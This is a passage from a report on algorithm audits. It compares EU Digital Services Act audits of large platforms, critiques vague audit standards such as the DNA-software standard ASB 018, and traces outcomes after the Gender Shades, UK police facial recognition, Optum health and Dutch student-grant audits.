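EY stated in its YouTube report that it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms, and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements. Holznagel calls this a white flag, since recommender systems create many of the risks the act addresses. Before any of these reports came out, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann had warned in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) that traditional auditors' standards could crowd out the methods researchers had developed for algorithms.

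### Four first-round reports compared

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, focusing on three duties that depend on how an algorithm behaves. Platforms must let users change how they get recommendations, must not target advertisements using sensitive data such as health or political opinions, and must not show profiled advertisements to anyone they know "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor. Profiling means using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour.

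| | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over recommendations | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the options existed and were easy to reach | Could not establish that the options had worked throughout the period |
| Protection of minors | Said it had validated the sorting of users into minors and adults | Took a user's age to be the age the user had stated | Reached no conclusion on the general duty to protect minors, which the Commission was investigating |
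| Sensitive data in advertising | Checked that advertisers could not select sensitive categories | Noted that advertisers were contractually responsible for the data they used | Tested whether the system blocked advertisements containing banned keywords |

EY used different tests at YouTube and Meta, so the variation did not come only from differences between audit firms. But its reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, although people use the two services differently.

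The second row matters most for children. If "reasonable certainty" means the age a user typed in, a 13-year-old who claims to be 20 counts as an adult in the audit. Meta had stopped showing advertisements to users it identified as minors, but that does not help a child it has classified as an adult. In its audit of YouTube, EY wrote that it had validated the classification "with reasonable accuracy", but it published neither a method nor an error rate, so readers cannot tell how often YouTube misclassified children.

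The tests on advertising have a similar gap. An advertiser who cannot select "depression" may still be able to reach people with depression by selecting interests that correlate with it. An auditor would have to examine who received the advertisements to detect this.

KPMG was more candid about TikTok's recommendation options, saying it lacked evidence to assess every change to the system over the year. Solarova and colleagues report that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted such limits. YouTube and Meta received positive ones despite comparable difficulties. This pattern gives an audit firm that wants to keep its client a reason not to look too closely. TikTok's negative conclusions also fit badly with the Commission's rules, under which an auditor needs reasonable assurance that the platform broke the law to give a negative conclusion, and should reach no conclusion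 if it merely lacks evidence.

Documents can also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite a study which found that TikTok attached the explanation "You commented on similar videos" to 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who only checked that explanations were present would have passed them.

The comparison covers four reports by two firms, about 180 pages. The researchers had only the public versions, without the confidential annexes, where auditors may have described their tests in more detail. They could compare only what auditors said they had done, and confidentiality agreements would probably have kept the auditors from answering questions. They also left out X, whose auditor, FTI, may have been the most demanding of the first round. FTI audited X's compliance with the risk assessment duties even though the Commission was investigating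 it, and wrote that it had not seen evidence of "robust and effective" assessments. The study is therefore good evidence that checks were weak and inconsistent at some of the largest platforms, but it does not show how all auditors work.

### What test accounts saw on TikTok

Solarova and several of her co-authors then tested one of these duties themselves. For *The DSA's Blind Spot*, they created pairs of TikTok accounts in Germany, one for a minor aged 16 or 17 and one for an adult aged 20 or 21. The accounts in each pair had the same gender and the same interest in beauty, fitness or gaming. The researchers dropped a fourth pair, interested in politics, because they could not classify its videos reliably. TikTok knew the users' ages only from the dates of birth entered at registration.

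The accounts spent a day searching for videos on their topic, watching them to the end, and liking and saving them. Then, over ten days in December 2025, each pair used TikTok at the same time for an hour a day, engaging with videos on its topic and skipping the rest. The six accounts received 7,095 videos, of which an AI model classified 1,346 as advertising. Two researchers checked 113 of its classifications and agreed with about nine in ten.

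The study separates formal advertisements, which someone pays TikTok to show, from promotions that brands and influencers post as ordinary videos. Only the first kind counts as advertising under the act. For each account, the researchers calculated the percentage of advertisements that matched its interest. They then subtracted the percentage on the same topic among advertisements shown to accounts in the same age group with other interests. For example, 136 of the 148 brand and influencer promotions (92%) shown to the minor's account with an interest in beauty were about beauty, compared with 5 of 89 (6%) for the other two minors' accounts, so the "profiling effect" was 86 percentage points.

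| Interest | Formal advertisements, minor | Formal advertisements, adult | Other promotions, minor | Other promotions, adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | −24 | +16 | +86 | +60 |
| Fitness | None shown | +10 | +84 | +67 |
| Gaming | +33 | +14 | +93 | +87 |

The researchers concluded that TikTok complied with the ban on profiled advertising to minors. The formal audit seems to have reached the same result, though it covered a different period. Holznagel does not list this ban among the duties that KPMG skipped at TikTok, and no platform received a negative conclusion on it in the first round, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

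The behavioural evidence for compliance is limited, however. The three minors saw only 28 formal advertisements between them, against 515 for the adults. The gaming minor's result rests on three matching advertisements out of seven, compared with two out of 21 for the other minors. The researchers found that gap statistically significant, but their test is unreliable for such small numbers. An exact calculation shows that a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in 12. The AI model may also have misclassified a few of the 28 advertisements. These results give no good reason to accuse TikTok of profiling minors for formal advertisements, but the sample is too small to rule it out.

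The other promotions matched the minors' interests so closely that TikTok must have learned those interests. The lack of clear profiling in formal advertisements was therefore not due to unconvincing fake accounts.

They also expose the gap in the law. TikTok has to offer creators a labelling tool, but the act doesn't directly require it to add a missing label. Creators had labelled only 14 of the 237 promotions shown to minors. The recommender system probably treats an unlabelled promotion like any other video, so the high figures may mostly reflect how strongly TikTok personalises the whole feed. A comparison with videos that promoted nothing could settle this. The cause makes little practical difference to a 16-year-old who keeps seeing unlabelled beauty promotions.

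A compliance auditor could do her job correctly and not report this, because it is not a breach. The researchers found it because they first looked at what the accounts saw, then asked which parts the law covered. They want EU law to define advertising by its commercial purpose rather than by whether the platform is paid to show it.

The study used only one account for each combination of age and interest, in one country, on TikTok's website. The accounts were new, and each had a single interest, unlike most teenagers' accounts.

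### The second and third rounds

The second round of reports came out in late 2025 and covered 23 services. KPMG's comparison with the first round gives these results:

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinion hardly changed because one failure is enough to make it negative, so a platform that broke one rule gets the same opinion as one that broke 20. Only Stripchat, a pornography site, got a fully positive opinion.

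The results for individual duties look better, but the three shares add up to 100%, so they exclude every duty on which an auditor reached no conclusion. KPMG, which audits some of these platforms, interprets the change as a steady improvement. Platforms may well have fixed faults, but a change in how auditors test or judge could produce the same results. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to the largest share of negative conclusions of any service. Part of that increase may be due to KPMG's counting method, because Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion per article of the law and KPMG applied it to every duty in the article.

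Auditors no longer reached any negative conclusions about recommender systems. All of them examined the results of a platform's procedures directly, and some also checked its internal controls. Many platforms still disclosed too little about how much weight their algorithms give to different factors. Most auditors now included a table of conclusions for each duty, but they did not consistently explain how they had tested compliance. This makes the reports hard to use as the "comparative basis for public scrutiny" that the European Commission had promised.

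The reports for 2026 were available by the start of December. Scott and Jahangir (2026) describe such documents as "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand" in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. Their outlet, Tech Policy Press, built a library that lets readers search the reports with an AI assistant.

*Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026) predicted that this third round would cover more than the earlier ones, including commitments on disinformation and new rules on researchers' access to data. It also predicted that auditors would draw on the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, under which a user's stated age alone is no longer enough to protect minors. The guidelines are not binding, and they concern the general duty to protect minors, not the advertising ban. But they make it harder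 for an auditor to defend the reading of "reasonable certainty" that EY accepted at Meta.

AI chatbots will soon face these audits too. Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, with extra duties from the end of December. Under the delegated regulation, its auditor should finish the first report within a year of those duties starting.

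### Where audits and investigations meet

The Commission's investigations have had a more visible effect on the audits than the reverse. In the first round, EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions at Facebook, because the Commission was investigating and might hold contrary evidence. As a result, the public learns least from auditors about the duties that most concern the regulator. Holznagel finds no basis in Article 37 for withholding conclusions on these grounds and points out that Facebook had cooperated fully.

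KPMG, for example, reached no conclusion on TikTok's archive of advertisements in the first round of audits. In 2025 the Commission obtained binding commitments from TikTok to make the archive more complete and accessible, so the Commission's decision neither confirmed nor contradicted the audit.

X's case is harder to interpret. FTI reported many problems in the first round. X then seems to have replaced FTI with the accounting firm BDO, which is named in the title of the file containing X's response to the second audit (X, 2025). According to KPMG, the second audit reached no negative conclusion on any individual duty. The Commission imposed the €120 million fine three months after X published its response.

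Two things may explain this apparent contradiction. KPMG attributes X's negative overall opinion to the number of open investigations, and the auditor may have declined to judge the duties the Commission was examining. X may also have corrected some of the faults that FTI found. Still, a platform that can change auditors after a critical report has the same power as the factories in Gujarat. The first audit also could not have prompted the Commission's proceedings, which began in December 2023, eight months before the audit was due.

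By January 2026 the Commission had opened 15 investigations under the act and concluded three, one with the fine and two with binding commitments. In November 2026 the European Commission (2026) announced a new preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the act, but its brief notice did not mention an audit.

### What each kind of audit can see

Compliance auditors can see internal procedures that test accounts cannot reveal. The act requires platforms to prioritise reports of illegal content from "trusted flaggers", organisations with recognised expertise. In the second round, 23% of the conclusions on this duty were negative. Some platforms had no technical means of identifying those reports. An outsider would have noticed only that some posts stayed up for a long time.

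Another 43% of services failed the duty to promptly tell people who reported a post what the platform had decided and how to challenge the decision. The audits have also made some internal rules public. Facebook, for instance, treats someone as a frequent offender after seven violations in a year, and the first penalty is a 24-hour block.

Solarova and colleagues therefore want to keep the compliance audits and add behavioural tests. Outside researchers could run these tests as recognised auditors, check an accounting firm's results, or assess whether a platform was making a genuine effort. For example, they propose comparing minors' and adults' accounts for 20 days by counting the advertisements that match each user's interests. If the count for minors was not significantly lower than the count for adults, they would conclude that the platform profiles minors.

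That rule would fail platforms that had complied. A small test often finds no significant difference even where a real one exists. A platform that profiled nobody would also fail, because its minors and adults would see equally few matching advertisements. The later TikTok study avoided the second problem by comparing minors with other minors. A regulator that adopted such tests would also have to set a minimum number of advertisements to reduce the first problem.

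The delegated regulation already lets auditors test algorithms whenever they think it necessary, and use published research when they assess how a platform handles risks. Holznagel argues that there is so much evidence of harm from recommender systems that auditors should have reasonable doubts, which would make the tests compulsory.

A commissioned auditor could also run a better test than outsiders can. She could create the same kind of accounts and compare their activity with the platform's own logs to see whether the platform had registered their likes. To check whether formal advertisements followed users' interests, she could ask for the delivery records of every one shown to users under 18, rather than relying on 28. Outside researchers could repeat a small part of the test without the platform's help to confirm that the records match what users see.

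## How the wording of an audit standard lets hollow audits pass

Auditors under the Digital Services Act could leave algorithms untested because the rules gave them so much discretion. The wording of a rule can limit what an audit finds even if the auditor is honest and has full access. If a standard requires little, an operator can commission a shallow audit and still truthfully say it complied.

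### Audit washing

Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu, in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), compare audit washing to greenwashing, in which a company uses cosmetic measures to gain a reputation for protecting the environment. They cite HireVue, which advertised that its hiring product had passed a civil rights audit. Critics questioned how independent the auditors were and how much they had examined, and anyone who wanted to read the result had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

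Google's case shows that an outside reviewer does not solve the problem. American regulators often require companies that have violated privacy to obtain outside assessments. Google's suggested perfect compliance, even though the company lost several court rulings during the same period, some suggesting it had broken wiretapping law. Goodman and Trehu explain that such assessments measure a company against its own goals rather than an outside standard.

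They want every audit rule to answer four questions:

- Who conducts the audit, and with what qualifications, independence and access?
- What does the auditor examine, and at what point in the system's life?
- Why is the audit taking place, and what happens if the system falls short?
- How does the auditor test the system, and against what standard?

The Netherlands Court of Audit answered most of these questions when it examined nine government algorithms in 2022. It published its criteria, which covered management, data, privacy, security and ethics, and sent at least two auditors to each agency to read documents, interview staff and observe. Six of the nine algorithms failed. A broad audit with fixed criteria can therefore reach unfavorable findings, although Goodman and Trehu think the court described its methods too loosely for anyone to compare the results with those of other audits.

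In *The Audit Society*, the British accounting scholar Michael Power (1999) described the underlying problem before algorithm audits were widely known. He argues that politicians' demands for accountability led organisations to formalise their work so that auditors could check it. Auditors came to examine internal controls much more often than the results those controls were supposed to produce. For example, an auditor might confirm that a hospital answers every complaint within 20 days, but staff can meet that target by sending a standard letter without addressing the cause of the complaints. Power warns that audits can in this way distort the work they are meant to check.

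### What DNA software calculates

The most detailed evidence on how wording produces hollow audits comes from forensic science. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) studied ASB 018, an American standard for validating probabilistic genotyping software. Crime laboratories use this software on DNA samples that are too complex to interpret by eye, often because several people's DNA is mixed together.

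An analyst gives the software data from the crime scene sample, the suspect's DNA profile and her own estimate of how many people contributed to the sample. The software then calculates a likelihood ratio. For a sample from three people, it is:

likelihood ratio = probability of the data if the suspect and two unknown people contributed ÷ probability of the data if three unknown people contributed

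A ratio of 1,000 means that the data are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if he did not. It does not mean that the odds are 1,000 to 1 that he contributed. If the other evidence put those odds at 1 to 10,000, the DNA would raise them to 1 to 10, so he would still probably not be a contributor.

In March 2025 the developers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, said that 91 American laboratories were using it and that it had featured in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

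Before a laboratory uses such a program on real cases, it must test it on samples whose contributors it knows. Jin and colleagues treat this "internal validation" as an audit. The validation should establish the range of samples on which the software works well enough, for instance mixtures of up to four people with at least a certain amount of DNA. Judges use this range to decide whether a jury may hear the result. Federal courts in California and New York excluded results in 2024 and 2025 because the samples fell outside the laboratory's validated range.

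Judges may also give weight to the standard. In 2023 a federal court in Pennsylvania treated one program's compliance with ASB 018 and similar standards as a reason to admit its results. If a laboratory can comply without testing the software properly, the standard can make weak evidence look reliable to a judge.

### Five reports that could all pass

The standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published ASB 018 in 2020. Jin and colleagues compared it with five validation reports on STRmix, dated 2016 to 2024, from laboratories in New York City, Colorado, Palm Beach and Maryland. They concluded that all five could be read as compliant but fell short of the standard's aims.

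The laboratories mostly tested the software without the people who operate it. Palm Beach and Maryland gave it the true number of contributors, which an analyst in a real case does not know. New York's 2021 tests used analysts' estimates instead. The analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and several true contributors then received ratios that wrongly favored excluding them as contributors. The laboratory wrote that a trained analyst would notice certain odd results and correct them, but it never tested whether analysts could.

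The reports also rarely treated errors as failures. Maryland found that up to 16% of true contributors and up to 1.3% of non-contributors got misleading results, and concluded that the software had performed "as expected". It had not said beforehand what error rates it would accept. New York described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix".

The laboratories had some basis for this. Even a program that calculates perfectly will sometimes give an innocent person a high ratio, because his DNA happens to resemble the mixture. But probability theory limits how often this can happen. On average, a correct program should give a ratio of 1,000 or more to at most 1 in 1,000 unrelated people who did not contribute to the mixture. The laboratories could have given the word "expected" a definite meaning by comparing their false positives with that limit.

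None of the five laboratories used the errors it found to rule out any type of sample. Some decided to report ratios in a middle range, such as 0.001 to 1,000, as inconclusive. An analyst could still use the software on a sample it handles badly and report an extreme ratio that is wrong. Colorado found several false negatives and advised its analysts to "exhibit caution".

### The words that let them pass

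Jin and colleagues traced each of these gaps to the text of the standard:

| Wording in ASB 018 | What a laboratory could do and still comply |
|---|---|
| Studies shall "address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision | Report error rates without deciding which rates are acceptable |
| Studies shall "consider" the effect of misjudging the number of contributors | Note whether the ratio rises or falls, without counting wrong results |
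| The laboratory shall perform "sufficient" studies | Test precision (how closely repeated runs agree) on a single four-person sample |
| Validation determines the system's "limitations", a term the standard never defines | Describe errors without restricting use |
| The "system" means software, or software and hardware | Leave the analyst out |
| Samples shall represent the range the laboratory intends to analyse | Never state that range |
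| "The laboratory shall validate" the system | Possibly let the developer run the tests and review a summary |

The last row may describe what happened in Colorado, where a memo shows that the developer submitted the summary and data files for the validation.

Another problem is that the standard covers error rates and the analyst's inputs in separate clauses. A laboratory can satisfy the first by measuring errors using the true number of contributors, and the second by varying that number in a separate experiment and observing how the ratio changes. Neither experiment shows how often an analyst's mistake leads to a wrong result.

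The clause on this point states that studies "shall also consider the effect of overestimating and underestimating the number of contributors". A testable version might read:

> The laboratory's own analysts shall estimate the number of contributors in each test mixture without knowing the true number, and the laboratory shall run the software with their estimates. A mixture fails if any true contributor gets a ratio below 1, or any tested non-contributor gets a ratio above 1,000. The laboratory shall group the mixtures by the analysts' estimates and publish the failures in each group. It shall not use the software in casework on mixtures in a group unless it has shown, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of mixtures in that group fail.

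This version specifies who does the work, what counts as a failure and what happens after one. It groups mixtures by the analysts' estimates because analysts in real cases have only estimates to rely on.

It also replaces "sufficient" with a sample size that anyone can calculate. If 5% of five-person mixtures fail, a laboratory that tests 17 of them, as Maryland did, has a 42% chance of seeing no failures (0.95¹⁷ ≈ 0.42). With New York's 40 mixtures, the chance is 13%. It drops below 5% only at 59 mixtures, so a laboratory would need to test at least 59 in each group, or 93 if one of them failed.

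The study does not show that forensic laboratories routinely pass inspection with bad validations. Jin and colleagues deliberately read every clause as leniently as possible, and an accreditation inspector might be stricter. Only Maryland's report claims to comply with ASB 018, and three of the others predate it. The five reports were the only ones in a voluntary public archive, out of perhaps 100 in the country. The study did not examine whether STRmix had given wrong results in any actual case.

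But the dates also count against the standard, because if laboratories could comply with reports they had written before it existed, it did not require them to change anything. Other forensic scientists had warned in 2020 that a court might see that a standard exists and look no further.

### The dispute over standardising

One response to ASB 018 is to write stricter standards, and another is to rely on standards less. At the Barcelona conference, Michael Veale objected to letting standards bodies settle political questions. He thought they should refuse such work even if the European Commission asked them. According to Computer Weekly, he said that people's worries about algorithms reflect worries about their societies, and that passing these to standards bodies would end in "a crisis of legitimacy".

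Those who favour standards argue that without them, auditors will each choose their own methods, as several firms have done, and nobody will be able to compare results or show that an auditor did poor work. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) accept this in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, but they consider fixed standards harmful too, because AI changes too quickly. An audit designed for ChatGPT at its launch in 2022 would not have covered the images it could handle a year later. A fixed numerical limit also encourages companies to stop improving once they meet it.

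They propose a permanent board that would keep revising the standards, as the Financial Accounting Standards Board does for American company accounts. It would include developers, auditors, regulators and people harmed by AI systems. The board would set principles, such as openness about training data, and adapt detailed rules to each use.

Manheim and colleagues also insist that a company must be able to do badly in an audit. Developers often quietly repair the faults an auditor finds and then release the product. The auditor should report those faults anyway, because submitting an unsafe system reveals something about how the company works. The auditor should also treat it as a warning sign if the company's own staff recorded no safety failures before the audit.

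The two sides are closer than they seem. Manheim and colleagues write that an audit should establish facts and leave lawmakers to judge them. For example, an auditor can find out whether a developer trained its model on copyrighted books without deciding whether it should have. Veale could accept a standard for that kind of fact-finding. But Manheim and colleagues also want standards bodies to define tests that a model must pass before release, and a board that did this would be making the political choices that Veale does not want it to make.

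A board would not guarantee good wording either. ASB 018 came from a standing board accredited under American rules that require openness, balance and consensus. Jin and colleagues suspect that flexible wording appeals to the laboratories that have to follow a standard, and they recommend giving defence lawyers and independent scientists a part in writing standards. Manheim and colleagues acknowledge that industry could capture the process, but leave the board's funding and structure for companies, auditors and governments to work out.

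The DNA example suggests that a standard can fix most of an audit's procedure in advance: who runs each test, how many cases it needs, how to calculate errors, and what to publish. It can also require the operator to declare an acceptable error rate before testing starts. But precise rules do not help much if they cover the wrong thing. Under New York's hiring law, for example, an auditor applied the law's exact formula to random scores.

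A standard cannot list every harm in advance, because auditors learn about some harms only by talking to staff and affected people. Experts also cannot derive the acceptable error rate from statistics, because the 5% in the rewritten clause is a judgement about how much risk of misleading evidence a court should tolerate. A laboratory that chose its own rate could choose a lenient one, but it would have to publish it, and a defence lawyer could then challenge it in court.

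### Certificates and self-assessment in 2026

ISO/IEC 42006, the newest international standard for AI auditors, deals mainly with who the auditors are. Published in July 2025, it sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, including requirements on auditors' competence, impartiality and time spent on an audit. This should make it harder for unqualified firms to sell certificates.

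The certificate, however, covers the organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures for managing risk. The certifier does not have to measure how a particular model treats people, so a company could hold a valid certificate while one of its products discriminates, which is the kind of gap Power described.

The EU's AI Act relies even less on outsiders. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and Article 43 lets most developers of systems for the uses the Act lists, including hiring, education, public benefits and policing, assess their own compliance. The developer checks its quality management system and technical documents, then signs a declaration. An outside body has to take part mainly when a developer of certain biometric systems has not fully applied the official standards, or when the AI belongs to a product, such as a medical device, that already needs outside approval.

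These "harmonised" standards spell out the act's general requirements in detail. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews whether a standard accurately reflects the law. If it does, the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal, and authorities presume that a developer who follows it meets the requirements it covers. A self-assessing developer can therefore rely on the standard's wording much as a crime laboratory relies on ASB 018.

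Only the first of these standards is ready. CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies that write them, announced a standard for quality management systems in July (*EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). Digital Policy Alert records that the standard took legal effect on October 14, 2026. It supports Article 17 of the act, which concerns how a developer organises its work, so it too covers an organisation's controls. Standards on risk management, cybersecurity and record-keeping are to follow. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 35 documents that the responsible committee is still developing.

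The delay has changed the law's timetable. The European Commission extended the standards bodies' deadline from April 2025 to August 2026, when the high-risk rules were supposed to start. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the act to postpone those rules until December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one aim was to give companies the standards before they had to comply.

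CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a decision to let an AI standard skip the final formal vote if the public consultation on the draft goes well. The committee then deals with any comments in the next version, so an objection to a vague word may have no effect until developers have already used the first version to assess themselves.

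On November 27, 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make these bodies' process for writing AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

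## What happened to systems after they were audited

Better standards would make it harder for a bad system to pass an audit, but an operator that gets a bad result still has to decide what to do about it. It may issue a statement and leave the system alone. It may repair the model, change how staff use it, withdraw it, or compensate the people it harmed. Each outcome needs its own evidence:

| Outcome | Evidence that it happened | What may stay the same |
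|---|---|---|
| Public statement | The operator's own words | The system and its effects |
| Patched model | The same test on the new version, with cases the developer has not seen | How staff use the output |
| Changed process | Logs or observation showing that staff follow the new rules | Faults in the model |
| Withdrawal | Confirmation that the operator has stopped, and what it does instead | Past decisions, and the same product elsewhere |
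| Redress | Payments or reversed decisions, compared with the number of people harmed | Future decisions |
| Improvement for the people affected | Their outcomes before and after | Possibly nothing, but the audit may not be the cause |

An operator may improve a system for reasons unrelated to an audit, so researchers also need to compare audited systems with unaudited ones. Suppose an audited product's error rate falls from 20% to 8% in a year, while the rate for similar unaudited products falls from 20% to 14%. The audit can account for about 6 of the 12 percentage points, assuming all the products would otherwise have improved at the same pace.

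### The Gender Shades re-test

The closest thing to such a comparison followed Gender Shades, the audit in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru measured how well commercial software told men from women in photographs. In May 2017 they tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) on portraits of members of parliament, with similar numbers of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people. They sent the companies the results that December and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018.

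In August 2018, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through the three products again. They also tested two companies that the first audit had not covered, Amazon and Kairos. The figures are error rates:

| | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
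| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Kairos (not in the first audit) | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon (not in the first audit) | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4% |

IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the results, and the other two named companies took about six months. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, performed in 2018 much as the named companies had in 2017. Raji and Buolamwini concluded that the audit had pushed the named companies to deal with the problem. They thought naming several competitors at once had helped, since none of them would want to be the last to improve. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates, which is stronger evidence than the timing that the audit prompted them.

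The comparison has a serious gap because nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved just as quickly from a worse starting point. Raji and Buolamwini also did not choose these two companies at random. They picked Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades, which suggests the audit had already affected Kairos to some degree. With only five companies, Amazon and Kairos would have taken the bottom two places one time in ten if the order were random.

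The companies might also have become better at portraits like these without improving on other photographs. The researchers had not shared their portraits, but they had published enough detail for a company to rebuild the set. IBM made its own version and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, counting only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. A customer who read only IBM's announcement would have thought the problem was nearly fixed.

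IBM tried to fix the bias by making its training data more diverse, but it collected faces from photographs on Flickr without the consent of the people in them.

### Facial recognition since Gender Shades

Guessing someone's gender is a different task from identifying them, and improving the first does not improve the second. When the American standards institute NIST tested identification in 2019, it found that false positive rates often varied between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100.

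NIST now compares the groups on which each submitted face recognition algorithm performs best and worst. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false matches arise mainly because faces resemble one another, and occur even in perfect photographs. Better lighting can help software match two pictures of the same person, but it will not stop the software from confusing two different people. One possible cause of the differences between groups is that the training data includes too few people from some of them.

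British police briefly acted on a test of this kind. They use software from Cognitec to compare pictures of suspects with about 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test it. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned from the test in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under.

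The chiefs' national council ordered forces to use a higher confidence threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month. The complaint had some basis, since a higher threshold can remove correct matches along with wrong ones, but the drop is not enough to tell how many of the lost leads were correct.

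The public learned about the bias more than a year later. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) described it as affecting "a limited set of circumstances" and gave no error rates by group. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reported those rates from the full test. At one of the lower settings, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects, 5.5% for Black subjects and 9.9% for Black women. The ICO, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that officials had not told it about the bias despite regular contact.

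The Home Office had by then bought a replacement algorithm, which it said could run without significant differences between groups. In the meantime it relied on human review, in which a trained user and then an investigating officer must check every possible match. It asked the police inspectorate to find out how well these checks worked.

The inspectors reported in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), some investigators did not know that a match was a lead, not evidence. In a small number of cases, officers had relied too heavily on matches and taken inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Their inspection of police work showed that the human check was unreliable too, which the laboratory could not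 establish by measuring the software's bias.

That month the Home Office announced new legislation and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Two years after the first warning, the test had led to a new algorithm, reissued guidance and a promised law, but the measure that reduced the bias immediately had lasted about a month.

### The health algorithm that predicted cost

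In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues published an audit of a commercial model that American health providers used to choose patients for extra care. They had one hospital's records on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients, so they could compare each patient's risk score with how ill the patient was.

The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The model did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than equally ill white patients, partly because they had less access to care, so the model scored them as healthier than they were.

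The increase in the share of Black patients selected, from 17.7% to 46.5%, measures this bias and is not the result of a repair. It comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. They also trained new models on the hospital's records. Black patients made up 26.7% of the top group when the model predicted chronic illness, compared with 14.1% when it predicted total cost. Changing the target made a large difference, but a smaller one than the simulation suggests.

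The developer, Optum, repeated the main analysis on its own records of about 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and Optum then tried a version that predicted health as well as cost, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

This is strong evidence that the repair worked on stored data, but much less is known about whether customers adopted it. Soon after the audit came out, New York's health and insurance regulators told Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth, to stop using the model unless the company could show that the model did not discriminate. Optum defended the model as an accurate predictor of cost. Neither response shows how many customers received a corrected version, or whether more Black patients got extra care. To find out, researchers would need enrolment records from hospitals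 that switched and those that did not.

### The Dutch student grants

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 it used a risk score to decide which students to investigate, often by visiting their address. If inspectors concluded that a student really lived with their parents, the student had to repay the extra money and pay a fine.

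In June 2023 Dutch journalists reported that almost all the accused students whose lawyers they had contacted had a migration background. The education minister suspended the score and ordered an investigation. In March 2024 the consulting firm PwC concluded that DUO had discriminated indirectly, and the minister apologised.

Algorithm Audit, a non-profit, also examined the score. DUO did not record students' origins, so the auditors needed figures from Statistics Netherlands to compare the groups. The comparison confirmed PwC's finding.

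In November 2024 the government promised to repay more than 10,000 students and set aside €61 million, or about €6,000 each. It cancelled the penalties because DUO had selected the students unlawfully, so no student had to prove that an inspector had made a mistake.

The minister suspended the score after the journalists' report and before either audit was complete, so the auditors cannot take credit for stopping it. But the journalists had evidence only about students who had hired lawyers, and those students might not have been typical. The auditors had the agency's records, which probably made it much harder for the government to limit repayment to the students who had gone to court. Even so, some students had waited more than a decade to be repaid.

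### What accompanied withdrawal

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 campaigns against algorithms to find out what happens before an operator abandons one. Operators had abandoned 24 of the systems and were still using the other 16, including VioGén, which Spain's Interior Ministry later replaced with a new version.

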